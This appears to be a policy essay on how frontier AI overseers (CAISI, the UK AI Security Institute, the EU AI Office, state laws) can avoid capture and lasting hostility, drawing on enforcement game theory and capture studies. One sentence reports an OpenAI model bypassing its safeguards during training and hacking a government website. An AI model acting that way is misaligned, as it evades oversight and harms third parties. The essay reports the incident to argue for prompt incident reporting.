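# Designing Frontier AI Regulators That Avoid Both Lasting Hostility and Capture

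## What are the two ways an AI regulator can fail, and who oversees frontier AI now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them (the frontier developers), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, governments have been setting up bodies to test and supervise these models. Some are regulators in the strict sense, meaning public bodies with legal power to make or enforce rules on firms. Others test and advise, and developers can legally ignore them. "Oversight body" is the wider term for any organisation that tests, audits or supervises firms, with or without legal power.

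A regulator needs things that are mostly held by the firms it oversees, such as knowledge of how the product works, access to it before release, and early notice when something has gone wrong. If it gets them by staying on good terms with the firms, it may come to serve their interests. If it treats the firms as enemies, they may hand over only the legal minimum, contest every order and look for politicians willing to cut its budget. Either way, the public gets less supervision than the law suggests.

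### Capture and entrenched opposition

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. This definition is narrower than everyday use of the word. A regulator may agree with a developer because it has found that the developer is right. A regulator that is weak because a government underfunded it has failed, but it has been captured only if the industry brought that about. Capture does not require bribes or job offers, since a shared outlook can have the same effect.

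A captured regulator can look much like a competent one from outside. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give more money and support to the small American centre that tests its models, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. A company would do this whether it wanted a capable examiner or expected a friendly one.

Entrenched opposition is hostility between a regulator and firms that persists because laws, procedures, staffing or political alliances sustain it. Disagreement alone does not qualify, and a regulator that never refuses a company anything is probably not doing its job. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to delay a model, and the developer sues. If engineers on both sides are sharing test results again a month after the judgment, they have moved past the dispute. The opposition has become entrenched if company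 lawyers now clear every message to the regulator, the regulator has replaced its engineers with litigators, and each side has allies in the legislature who gain from the fight. The hostility then no longer depends on the delayed model, and new leaders would not end it.

Capture and hostility seem to be separate problems rather than opposite ends of a scale of toughness. An agency can favour one developer and feud with another in the same year, and a moderate level of toughness would cure neither problem. Some design choices can also reduce the risk of one without increasing the risk of the other. For example, a legal right to examine a model makes the regulator less dependent on a company's goodwill, and it need not make the regulator more hostile.

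### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Every regulator faces some version of this problem, but frontier AI makes it worse, partly because there are so few firms. When US officials met the signatories of the White House's voluntary AI accord on 3 December 2026, the companies present were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and Nvidia mainly makes chips. A bank supervisor who falls out with one bank can still learn from many others, but an AI regulator that loses one developer's cooperation may lose its information about the most advanced model in the world. The same few officials and executives also meet repeatedly, which gives both friendships and grudges time to become entrenched.

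The companies hold most of the expertise too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, who came from AI safety organisations, academia and firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Many took a pay cut. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the American centre in mid-2026, once led model alignment at OpenAI. Hiring from the industry is close to unavoidable, because a government that refused would have an agency free of industry ties but with very little understanding of the systems it examined.

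Frontier AI models are harder for regulators to access than most products. The Associated Press contrasts them with cars, which American safety officials crash into walls with dummies inside, sharing the data with the public and setting national standards. Officials can do this without the manufacturer's consent. Testing how much an AI model could help with a cyberattack requires a version that does not refuse such requests, and if the company keeps the model on its own servers, only the company can supply that version. CAISI, the American centre, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which they do by agreement.

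The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates this dependence when it argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. Government testers in London and Washington have examined dozens of models between them, though they too relied on what the developers let them have.

AI also changes quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier testing methods looked only at the final answer. That was adequate for a chatbot. An AI agent carries out a chain of actions without a person prompting each one. It may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester can find only by reading every step. No standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A regulator's knowledge therefore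 goes out of date quickly, and the easiest way to update it is to ask the companies.

The last difficulty is that some of the possible harms are too large for trial and error. Car and aircraft safety improved in good part because investigators studied crashes, but that method works only if society can recover from the accidents. In late November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AI was approaching a point where systems could improve themselves without human direction, in ways that people might be unable to control. People disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen. Donald Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, and Jonathan Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer who surveys the American rules, treats the likelihood and timing of the gravest risks as uncertain.

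An overseer that cannot wait for a disaster has to learn from small failures. For example, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The developer is often the first, and sometimes the only one, in a position to notice such an event. A regulator of frontier AI therefore benefits greatly from prompt and candid reporting, but a company that expects every report to become evidence against it has a reason to disclose less.

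### The overseers in December 2026

Five arrangements matter most, two of them state laws. None requires a developer to obtain government approval before it releases a model.

| Body or law | Legal power over developers | Budget | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed | None of its own | $10m a year; about $15m this year with a loan, on Transformer's count | Before and after release, by voluntary agreement |
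| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | None | About £66m a year; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | Before release, by voluntary agreement |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines under the AI Act | Part of the European Commission's budget | A legal right to evaluate models, but no approval step before release |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Existing state offices do the work; no testing agency | Documents and incident reports |
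| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar duties to publish and report | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Documents and incident reports |

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones. But nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on its findings. Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, so an administration can change them at will. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write them into law and raise the centre's funding to $20m, but by late November none of the federal proposals for mandatory oversight that Tam surveys had passed.

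The centre's position has changed since the autumn. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though this report uses the older, more familiar name. It has no permanent director. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions, so the claim deserves some caution. Critics and supporters also disagree about what such a change would mean. It might bend the centre's findings to suit the industry or the president, or it might get the centre the attention and money it lacks.

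The more forceful American interventions have come from elsewhere in the government. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president. In October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), told AI companies to report incidents. The White House also finalised a voluntary federal framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models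 remains hidden* (2026). Developers in the United States therefore deal with a testing centre that has no power, while the officials who can block or delay their models follow no published procedure. Private influence and private grudges can both affect decisions more easily when officials don't have to give reasons.

Britain's AISI has far more money than CAISI but no more formal authority. The government gave it £240m in 2025, and the autumn Budget added £120m. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for the extra funding and welcomed it in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The announcement gives the £120m as a lump sum, so it can't simply be added to the annual £66m. Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times, probably because Transformer counts the loan.

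AISI's funding seems to help it find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that AISI found, and neither lists any from CAISI. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies may not publish everything that government testers tell them. AISI also has more influence than its legal position would suggest, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

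All of this depends on the developers' consent, because AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can no longer take the developers' goodwill for granted, after a White House request interrupted its early access for 17 days. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to put the institute on a statutory footing. The government had not done so by the start of December. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. These steps add prestige and perhaps some pressure, but a developer could still refuse to give AISI access.

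The EU AI Office is the only one of the three specialist bodies backed by legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can request documents. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access through the company's programming interface or to the source code. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict or recall a model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Act set these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026, so there is little experience of how providers respond to them. The Commission has also sought developers' cooperation. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main frontier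 developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow the pace of development.

American states have taken a narrower approach. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing severe risks and to report critical incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027, and Illinois has gone further by adding independent audits from 2028. These laws put few officials in daily contact with the companies, which limits the chance that familiarity will lead to capture. But the state must also rely on what developers choose to write, because it has no testers of its own to check those documents against the models.

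CAISI and AISI routinely examine models before release, but they cannot order companies to do anything. The Commission can issue orders, but it has no established role in the weeks before a release, when a model is easiest to change. Because CAISI and AISI need a company's consent to test its models, they have a constant incentive not to annoy it, even if all their staff are honest. The Commission's ability to fine companies after release gives those companies a reason to consult their lawyers before responding to it.

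## Why do regulators and firms become opponents, and why does it last?

A regulator and a firm can end up fighting even when both would rather cooperate. The political scientist John Scholz used game theory to explain how in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), which treats enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by exploiting the other, but if both try it, both do worse than if they had cooperated. In each round, the firm complies or evades. The regulator either enforces the rules by the letter or enforces them flexibly, overlooking trivial breaches and accepting cheaper ways to reach the same goal. Each side chooses before it knows what the other has done.

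Scholz illustrated his argument with two California pollution cases. In one district, a manufacturer persuaded the agency that changing its production process would cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would, and at lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it inefficiently. By Scholz's figures, pollution fell by 100 tons a year for $2m in the first case, and by 75 tons a year for $3m in the second.

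He then imagined two betrayals. The firm could overstate what its cheap alternative achieved, cutting only 50 tons at a cost of $1m. Or the agency could wait until the firm had paid for the alternative and then demand the scrubber as well, cutting 125 tons at a cost to the firm of $4m. The real firm and agency in the first case worried about both. The firm sent formal letters reporting its progress, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

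### One encounter and many

A constructed example with simpler numbers makes the logic easier to follow. Higher scores are better, and the names of the outcomes are Scholz's.

| Firm | Regulator | Firm's score | Regulator's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Flexible | 3 | 3 | Voluntary compliance |
| Evades | Flexible | 5 | 0 | Opportunism |
| Complies | By the letter | 0 | 5 | Harassment |
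| Evades | By the letter | 1 | 1 | Legalistic battles |

Suppose the two sides meet only once. If the regulator is flexible, the firm scores 5 by evading and 3 by complying. If the regulator enforces the rules to the letter, the firm scores 1 by evading and 0 by complying. The firm therefore evades in either case, and by the same reasoning the regulator enforces to the letter. Each scores 1, but each would have scored 3 if the firm had complied and the regulator had been flexible.

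Repeated encounters change this if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, starting flexibly and then copying what the firm did in the previous round. Let *w* be the chance of a further encounter. A firm that evades once and then goes back to complying first scores 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If there is a next round, the regulator punishes the firm while it complies, so it scores 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is therefore 3*w*, and complying is at least as good as evading once when *w* is at least 2/3. When *w* is exactly 2/3, the two sides can expect three encounters in total, including the first.

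A firm is less tempted to evade forever than to evade occasionally and then comply, so permanent evasion is easier to deter. Evading forever gains the same 2 points at first but loses 2 in every later round, and complying is already just as good when *w* is 1/2.

In Scholz's full model, *w* also includes the rate at which the firm discounts future money. The firm scores *t* for exploiting the regulator, *r* for mutual cooperation, *p* for mutual hostility and *s* for being exploited. It does better by cooperating if *w* is greater than both (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*). The second ratio applies to a firm that has already evaded and is deciding whether to return to compliance. In the constructed example the ratios are 2/3 and 1/4. In the pollution example both are 1/2. Scholz estimated *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company of the time, so most firms would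 have cooperated.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat works badly when people make mistakes. Suppose both sides play it, and the regulator wrongly accuses a compliant firm. The regulator scores 5 in that round and the firm 0. In the next round the firm retaliates by evading, while the regulator, which has seen only compliance, is flexible again. Now the firm scores 5 and the regulator 0, so the regulator retaliates. They can alternate like this indefinitely, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and each can truthfully say that it was only responding to the other. A second mistake can make both retaliate at once, and under strict tit-for-tat they then score 1 point each in every round from then on.

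The regulator can end the cycle by letting one evasion pass. The firm complies in the same round because it is copying the regulator's last flexible move, and both return to 3 points. But if the regulator forgives too readily, the firm gains by evading. When *w* is 0.9, one evasion gains the firm 2 points, and certain punishment takes away 2.7 on average. The regulator can therefore overlook about a quarter of evasions, chosen at random, before evading becomes worthwhile.

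Research on simpler games supports some leniency. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found, in tournaments and simulations, that a generous version did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. A contrite version, which doesn't hit back when punished for its own mistake, restored cooperation faster against players who had adapted. For a regulator, contrition would mean withdrawing a wrong accusation and tolerating the firm's angry response. Neither study observed real agencies, where an official who forgives a breach may have to explain it to a legislature.

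### What cooperation requires

Scholz gives three conditions for cooperation. The regulator must punish evasion but become flexible again when the firm complies. Most firms must care enough about future encounters for *w* to exceed its threshold. The law, the courts and the available technology must make cooperation worth more to both sides than conflict.

A regulator has some control over the third condition. In another of Scholz's examples, a firm cooperates only if *w* is above 0.67. If flexible enforcement cuts compliance costs by 10%, the threshold falls to 0.23. Lower penalties for cooperative firms have a similar effect. The size of the discount matters more than the size of the fine, because raising every penalty by the same amount leaves the threshold unchanged. If the agency gets better at monitoring compliant firms and extracts more from them without giving anything in return,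 the threshold rises to 0.92, so an agency that steadily asks more of its most cooperative firms can cause them to stop cooperating.

A regulator also has to punish the firms that will never cooperate. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who thought, from his experience at the wartime Office of Price Administration, that about 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would always try to break it. The remaining 75% would comply only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These figures are one official's impressions, but they help explain why a regulator that wants cooperation still needs the power to impose serious penalties.

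Potoski and Prakash (2004), in *The Regulation Dilemma*, extended this reasoning to environmental violations that firms discover in their own operations. The firm looks for violations and reports them, and the government gives it some relief from penalties in return. Both gain, but only if both cooperate. The government does better with deterrence if firms are likely to evade, and firms have a reason to evade if the government insists on rigid enforcement. Potoski and Prakash argue that the two sides can escape this dilemma through credible signals, which must be more burdensome for someone who is bluffing. A firm might report a violation that the regulator would probably never have found, and the regulator might publish a binding promise of leniency before it knows who will use it.

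This version is closer to the problem of frontier AI, where the regulator depends on developers to report their own failures.

### Why the hostility lasts

Hostility between regulators and firms can last for decades, although in theory tit-for-tat should end most fights soon after a firm returns to compliance. It lasts partly because legislatures often forbid regulators to be flexible.

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan call a regulation unreasonable when complying with it would do little to reduce harm, or would cost far more than the benefit justified. Even a sensible rule becomes unreasonable in some factories, because its writers could not foresee every case. In a passage that Scholz quotes, they write that an inspector who faithfully enforces every regulation may miss serious dangers that the rulebook does not mention, and also "alienates the regulated enterprise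 and encourages noncooperative attitudes". They also found that firms pass on methods of legal resistance to one another, so a new manager can inherit a quarrel with the regulator.

Legislatures had reasons for limiting discretion. Many of the inspectors whom Bardach and Kagan interviewed at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, could recall trusting a firm that then deceived them. Reformers also feared that friendly inspectors would end up serving industry. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, accept part of this argument. They point out that a regulator needs discretion to concentrate on firms with poor records, but that this discretion exposes it to pressure from interest groups. Lawmakers who remove discretion to prevent capture also remove the regulator's ability to reward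 cooperation.

Scandals also push regulators and firms toward conflict. Scholz notes that after a well-publicised disaster, an agency under pressure for results is likely to crack down on all firms, including those that have cooperated. In the terms of the game, it exploits firms that complied. Legislators also write new rules after a scandal and rarely repeal them when it fades, because a politician who removes a safety rule will take the blame for the next accident. Bardach and Kagan called this the regulatory ratchet. As the rules accumulate, inspectors have more of them that make little sense at the sites they inspect.

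Courts can make the conflict harder to end. Kagan later used the term adversarial legalism for a style of government in which opposing parties make and enforce policy through formal rules, lawsuits and penalties. He thought it characteristic of the United States, where citizens demand that government do a lot to protect them but distrust officials and divide power among many institutions. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, cites the law requiring environmental reviews of federal projects as an example. Once judges began to review whether agencies had complied, adversarial legalism became a regular part of attempts to build highways, license power plants and dredge harbours. Lawsuits expose abuses that officials and companies would prefer to settle quietly, but they also mean that an engineer who admits a doubt to an inspector may be helping the other side's lawyers.

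Outside allies can also reward hostility directly. Scholz shows this by adding political support to the agency's scores. If lenient enforcement brings the agency support worth more to it than 25 tons of pollution, the agency is better off being lenient whatever the firm does. The firm then evades every time, which Scholz calls the enforcement equivalent of capture. If campaigners or legislators reward strictness just as heavily, the agency is always better off being strict, and complying no longer earns the firm any leniency. Rewards that do not depend on the firm's behavior can therefore lead to either capture or entrenched opposition.

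Game theory leaves out resentment. In *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009), the Australian social scientist Valerie Braithwaite distinguishes resistance from dismissiveness. People who resist object to how an authority is using its power, but they still care what it thinks of them, and fair treatment can win them back. Dismissive people no longer accept that the authority has any claim on them, so they disengage or look for ways around the law. An AI developer that angrily disputes a test result would be resisting, while one that asks its lawyers how to relabel a model so that the testing rule no longer applies would be closer to dismissiveness. Officials may find the second company more pleasant to deal with, but Braithwaite's distinction suggests that they should worry about it more. Much of her evidence comes from surveys of individual taxpayers, so it applies to large companies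 only by analogy.

### Workplace safety in America and Sweden

Steven Kelman's *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden*, from the early 1980s, compares how two countries tried to protect workers from much the same dangers. Kelman found that OSHA and its Swedish counterpart adopted broadly similar safety rules but differed far more in how they made and enforced them.

Swedish officials worked out workplace safety rules with the national employers' federation and the unions, and the losing side seldom went to court. In the United States, OSHA held formal hearings at which each side built a record for the lawsuit it expected. The 1970 act that created OSHA required its inspectors to cite the violations they found and generally barred them from warning employers of a visit. Swedish inspectors gave advice and written instructions, rarely sought a penalty for a first violation, and dealt with safety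 representatives chosen by the workers.

In terms of Scholz's model, the American inspector could not make the first cooperative move because the law required enforcement by the letter, whereas the Swedish inspector could start flexibly and become stricter if an employer took advantage. OSHA had also begun by turning a large body of existing industry standards into binding rules, some of them trivial, so employers first encountered the new agency through citations for things they thought had nothing to do with safety.

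Kelman gave much of the credit to culture. He thought that Swedes had inherited a habit of deferring to the state and settling differences by agreement, while Americans were readier to assert their own interests against the government. But culture does not explain why some American regulators were cooperative too. Scholz, using Bardach and Kagan's figures, reports that OSHA had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, compared with one for every 77 at the Food and Drug Administration's food processing and storage division and one for every 63 at California's milk and dairy inspectorate. These smaller, more specialised inspectorates had a reputation for cooperation. Inspectors who visit often and know the industry can tell an honest mistake from an evasion.

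Institutions therefore seem to explain a good part of the difference, though two countries are too few to tell how much. Sweden also had powerful unions that could watch employers from inside the workplace, which is partly why its inspectors could be trusting.

### How well does the model fit frontier AI?

Frontier AI fits the idea of repeated encounters well, since the same few developers release new models several times a year. However, *w* also depends on how much a developer cares about later encounters. One that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry may care very little about them.

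Suppose a developer discounts the future at 0.8 a year, like Scholz's ordinary company, and sees a 30% chance each year that the regulator will lose its power. With one encounter a year, *w* is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so the developer evades. With four encounters a year, *w* from one encounter to the next is about 0.87, so the developer complies. Frequent checks can make up for considerable impatience, provided that each one reveals what the developer has done since the last.

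That may be too much to assume. Scholz represents uncertainty as a longer round. If an agency takes two years instead of one to discover what a firm did, the ordinary company's *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and if the agency never finds out, the firm always does better by evading. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can hide much more than a factory can. If an overseer has no legal right to inspect, its rounds may be very long, however often its staff meet the company's.

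The model also assumes that the regulator can punish. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI cannot, so neither can play tit-for-tat. They can cooperate, and if a developer exploits that, they can complain. The US Commerce Department has blocked AI models, but it followed no published procedure, and punishment encourages compliance only if firms can see what conduct led to it.

Because there are so few developers, they can also act together more easily. Scholz warns that a well-organised industry may jointly offer an isolated agency limited compliance in return for gentle enforcement. The agency is better off accepting if its only alternative is to fight every firm at once. Rivalry between developers makes such an agreement harder to keep, but it also gives each company more to gain from evading the rules to get ahead.

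Instability makes cooperation even more fragile. Scholz shows that firms may stop cooperating as soon as they expect an unfavourable change. If an American developer thinks the next administration will rename, redirect or abolish its overseer, it has less reason to build a good record with that overseer now.

Scholz's argument fits frontier AI least well where evasion could be catastrophic. Scholz counts it as an advantage of tit-for-tat that a persistent evader can exploit the regulator only once, but once may be too often if an AI model could help someone cause mass deaths. Suppose the regulator in the constructed example loses 1,000 points, instead of scoring 0, when a developer exploits its trust. Flexibility then yields more on average than the 1 point from mutual hostility only if the chance of evasion is below about 0.2%, or one in 500, and no regulator could be that sure of a company.

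This calculation assumes that strict enforcement would prevent the catastrophe, but it might not, because a hostile developer reveals less about what it has built. For the few dangers that society could not recover from, it would probably be better for the regulator to verify the facts itself every time, through compulsory checks on trusted and distrusted companies alike. Because these checks would be routine, a developer would have less reason to see them as an accusation. For late paperwork, disputed test methods and honestly reported mistakes, the regulator could still begin with trust and forgive the occasional lapse.

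## How does regulatory capture work, and how strong is the evidence?

A regulator that overlooks a minor breach may be rewarding a firm for complying, as Scholz recommended, or doing the industry a favour. Both look like leniency from outside, so telling them apart requires some idea of how industries obtain favours and what evidence this would leave.

### How an industry can steer its regulator

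George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. They tend to succeed because a favourable rule brings large benefits to a few firms and spreads its costs over everybody else. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $5 each and earns five firms $8m each. The customers lose $50m and the firms gain $40m, so the rule does more harm than good. But each firm would spend up to $8m to keep it, while a customer who gave up an afternoon to oppose it would lose more than the $5 at stake.

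Stigler's own examples were limits on truck weights and occupational licensing. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that these rules mostly came from state legislatures. An industry can therefore capture regulation before any agency starts to enforce it.

Stigler said less about why an official would cooperate. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out a firm's costs. The agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the firm's cost is either $60m or $100m. If the agency proves that it is $60m, the legislature pays $60m. If the agency reports that it found nothing, the legislature must pay $100m, because a high-cost firm would otherwise refuse the work. A low-cost firm would then make a $40m profit,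 so it would pay the agency up to $40m to hide the evidence.

The legislature can respond by rewarding officials for reporting evidence. If a favour such as a future job is worth only half as much to the official as it costs the firm, the firm can offer at most $20m of value, and the legislature can outbid it and still save money. The legislature can also give the firm less to protect. In Laffont and Tirole's model, it does this by weakening the firm's reward for cutting costs, which makes collusion less attractive but sacrifices some efficiency. Their model fits AI testing fairly well, since a tester who has found a dangerous capability could do the developer a large favour by calling the results inconclusive.

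Firms can also use threats. Carpenter and Moss describe models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears lawsuits or political retaliation. An agency may therefore be on terrible terms with an industry and still be captured by it.

An industry can influence a regulator without favours or threats if the regulator depends on it for information. Robert Jenkins chaired the trade association of Britain's investment managers during the 2008 crisis. In Pagliari's *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2012), he recalls that bankers went to Downing Street to advise on a problem they had largely created, and that almost nobody else was there to offer a different analysis.

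Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, uses American aviation to argue that close relations between regulators and industry can also help the public. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let airlines report safety problems in return for a waiver of most sanctions, and an independent scholar put the total at about 900,000 reports. But some FAA staff grew so close to managers at Southwest Airlines that they warned the airline of inspections and let it fly aircraft that violated a safety directive. Reiss concludes that researchers should study when close relations help and when they do harm, and that calling a relationship "capture" tends to end the discussion too early.

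James Kwak, a legal scholar, coined the term "cultural capture" for a subtler process in which officials adopt the industry's assumptions and vocabulary without noticing. They may identify with people in the industry, look up to them or move in the same social circles. Jenkins says that some British supervisors came to see the banks they oversaw as "clients". ProMarket, an economics publication, describes how this might happen at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The SEC's lawyers deal constantly with lawyers who defend companies and seldom meet those who sue the same companies on behalf of investors, so they could pick up the defence lawyers' dislike of private lawsuits. This is plausible, but frequent contact does not show that the defence lawyers have changed the SEC lawyers' views.

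### What counts as proof?

Stigler thought that researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained and who lost, and many economists followed him. Carpenter and Moss object that this makes capture far too easy to find, because almost any rule benefits somebody. They cite the economist Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had complied with it. Viscusi inferred that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have survived through inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American law.

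Even documents that seem to show capture may be weak evidence of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that it would come to share the railroads' views, and wrote that "the part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected, and that we would need to examine the Commission's decisions to know whether he was right.

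Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) makes the same point with a mathematical model of drug approval. The agency in the model learns about each product before approving it and also responds to political pressure. It can favour some producers over others even if no producer has influenced it. For example, patients with an untreated disease may press hard for the first drug and much less for the fifth, so the company that applies first gets a quicker decision.

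A firm's record can have a similar effect. Suppose an agency approves a drug once the odds that it is safe reach 19 to 1, and each successful trial doubles the odds. An established company with a good record starts at 4 to 1 and needs three successful trials, while a newcomer starts at even odds and needs five. A researcher who looked only at approval times would correctly find that the agency was easier on the established company, but would be wrong to conclude that the agency was captured.

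To separate such cases from real capture, Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should:

- give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that other people could challenge and show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

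Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss think the American case closest to meeting the standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business. Even in that case, they say, it is still hard to prove that the airlines caused the shift. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently the bigger problem.

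The requirement of intent suits a scholar who wants to accuse an industry, but it is less useful to someone designing an institution. Carpenter and Moss apply it to cultural capture too, so a change in officials' outlook counts only if firms set out to cause it. The public loses the same protection if daily contact alone brings inspectors round to the industry's view, so a designer would want to prevent both deliberate and unplanned shifts.

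Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Suppose a safety programme would be worth $100m a year to the public without undue industry influence. If that influence reduces its value to $40m, the programme is weakly captured, because the public is still better off with it than without it. If its value falls to minus $10m, the programme is strongly captured, and the public would be better off if it were abolished or completely replaced. The distinction depends on whether the public benefits overall, so even a programme run by officials who work entirely for the industry could be only weakly captured.

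This matters because people who find capture often then recommend deregulation. Where capture is weak, deregulating would lose the remaining $40m. Deregulation can also be what the industry wanted. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms weaken rules or enforcement to cut their own costs. They suspect this has been more common in recent decades than the use of rules against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. The studies in their book, on agencies ranging from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, generally found industry influence that was real but limited.

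### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best-measured mechanism of capture is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. In theory, an official who wants an industry job might go easy on possible employers, or might enforce the rules aggressively to display skills that those employers would pay for.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found leniency among examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether to grant patents. Busy supervisors tend to approve their decisions with little scrutiny, and many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file the applications. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners cannot pick the easy ones from a firm they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked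 about 1.02 million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners' later employers.

Patent examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant applications from firms that later hired them. The overall grant rate was 63%. The lower estimate allows for some examiners being generous to everybody and some firms filing better applications. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests they were of lower quality.

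Examiners may have joined firms because they were impressed by their work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that examiners might have joined but did not. With the fullest controls, departing examiners' grant rates were about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postcode as their future employer. They were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference, so loyalty to a place seems an unlikely explanation.

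The large sample makes the main result look more precise than it is. When Tabakovic and Wollmann exclude applications from an examiner's own future employer, the sample shrinks by only 171, so the direct estimate seems to be based on about 170 decisions. The lower estimate of 8.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 14. The results for neighbouring firms draw on more cases and show an effect in the same direction, which makes the overall finding fairly convincing, although it comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

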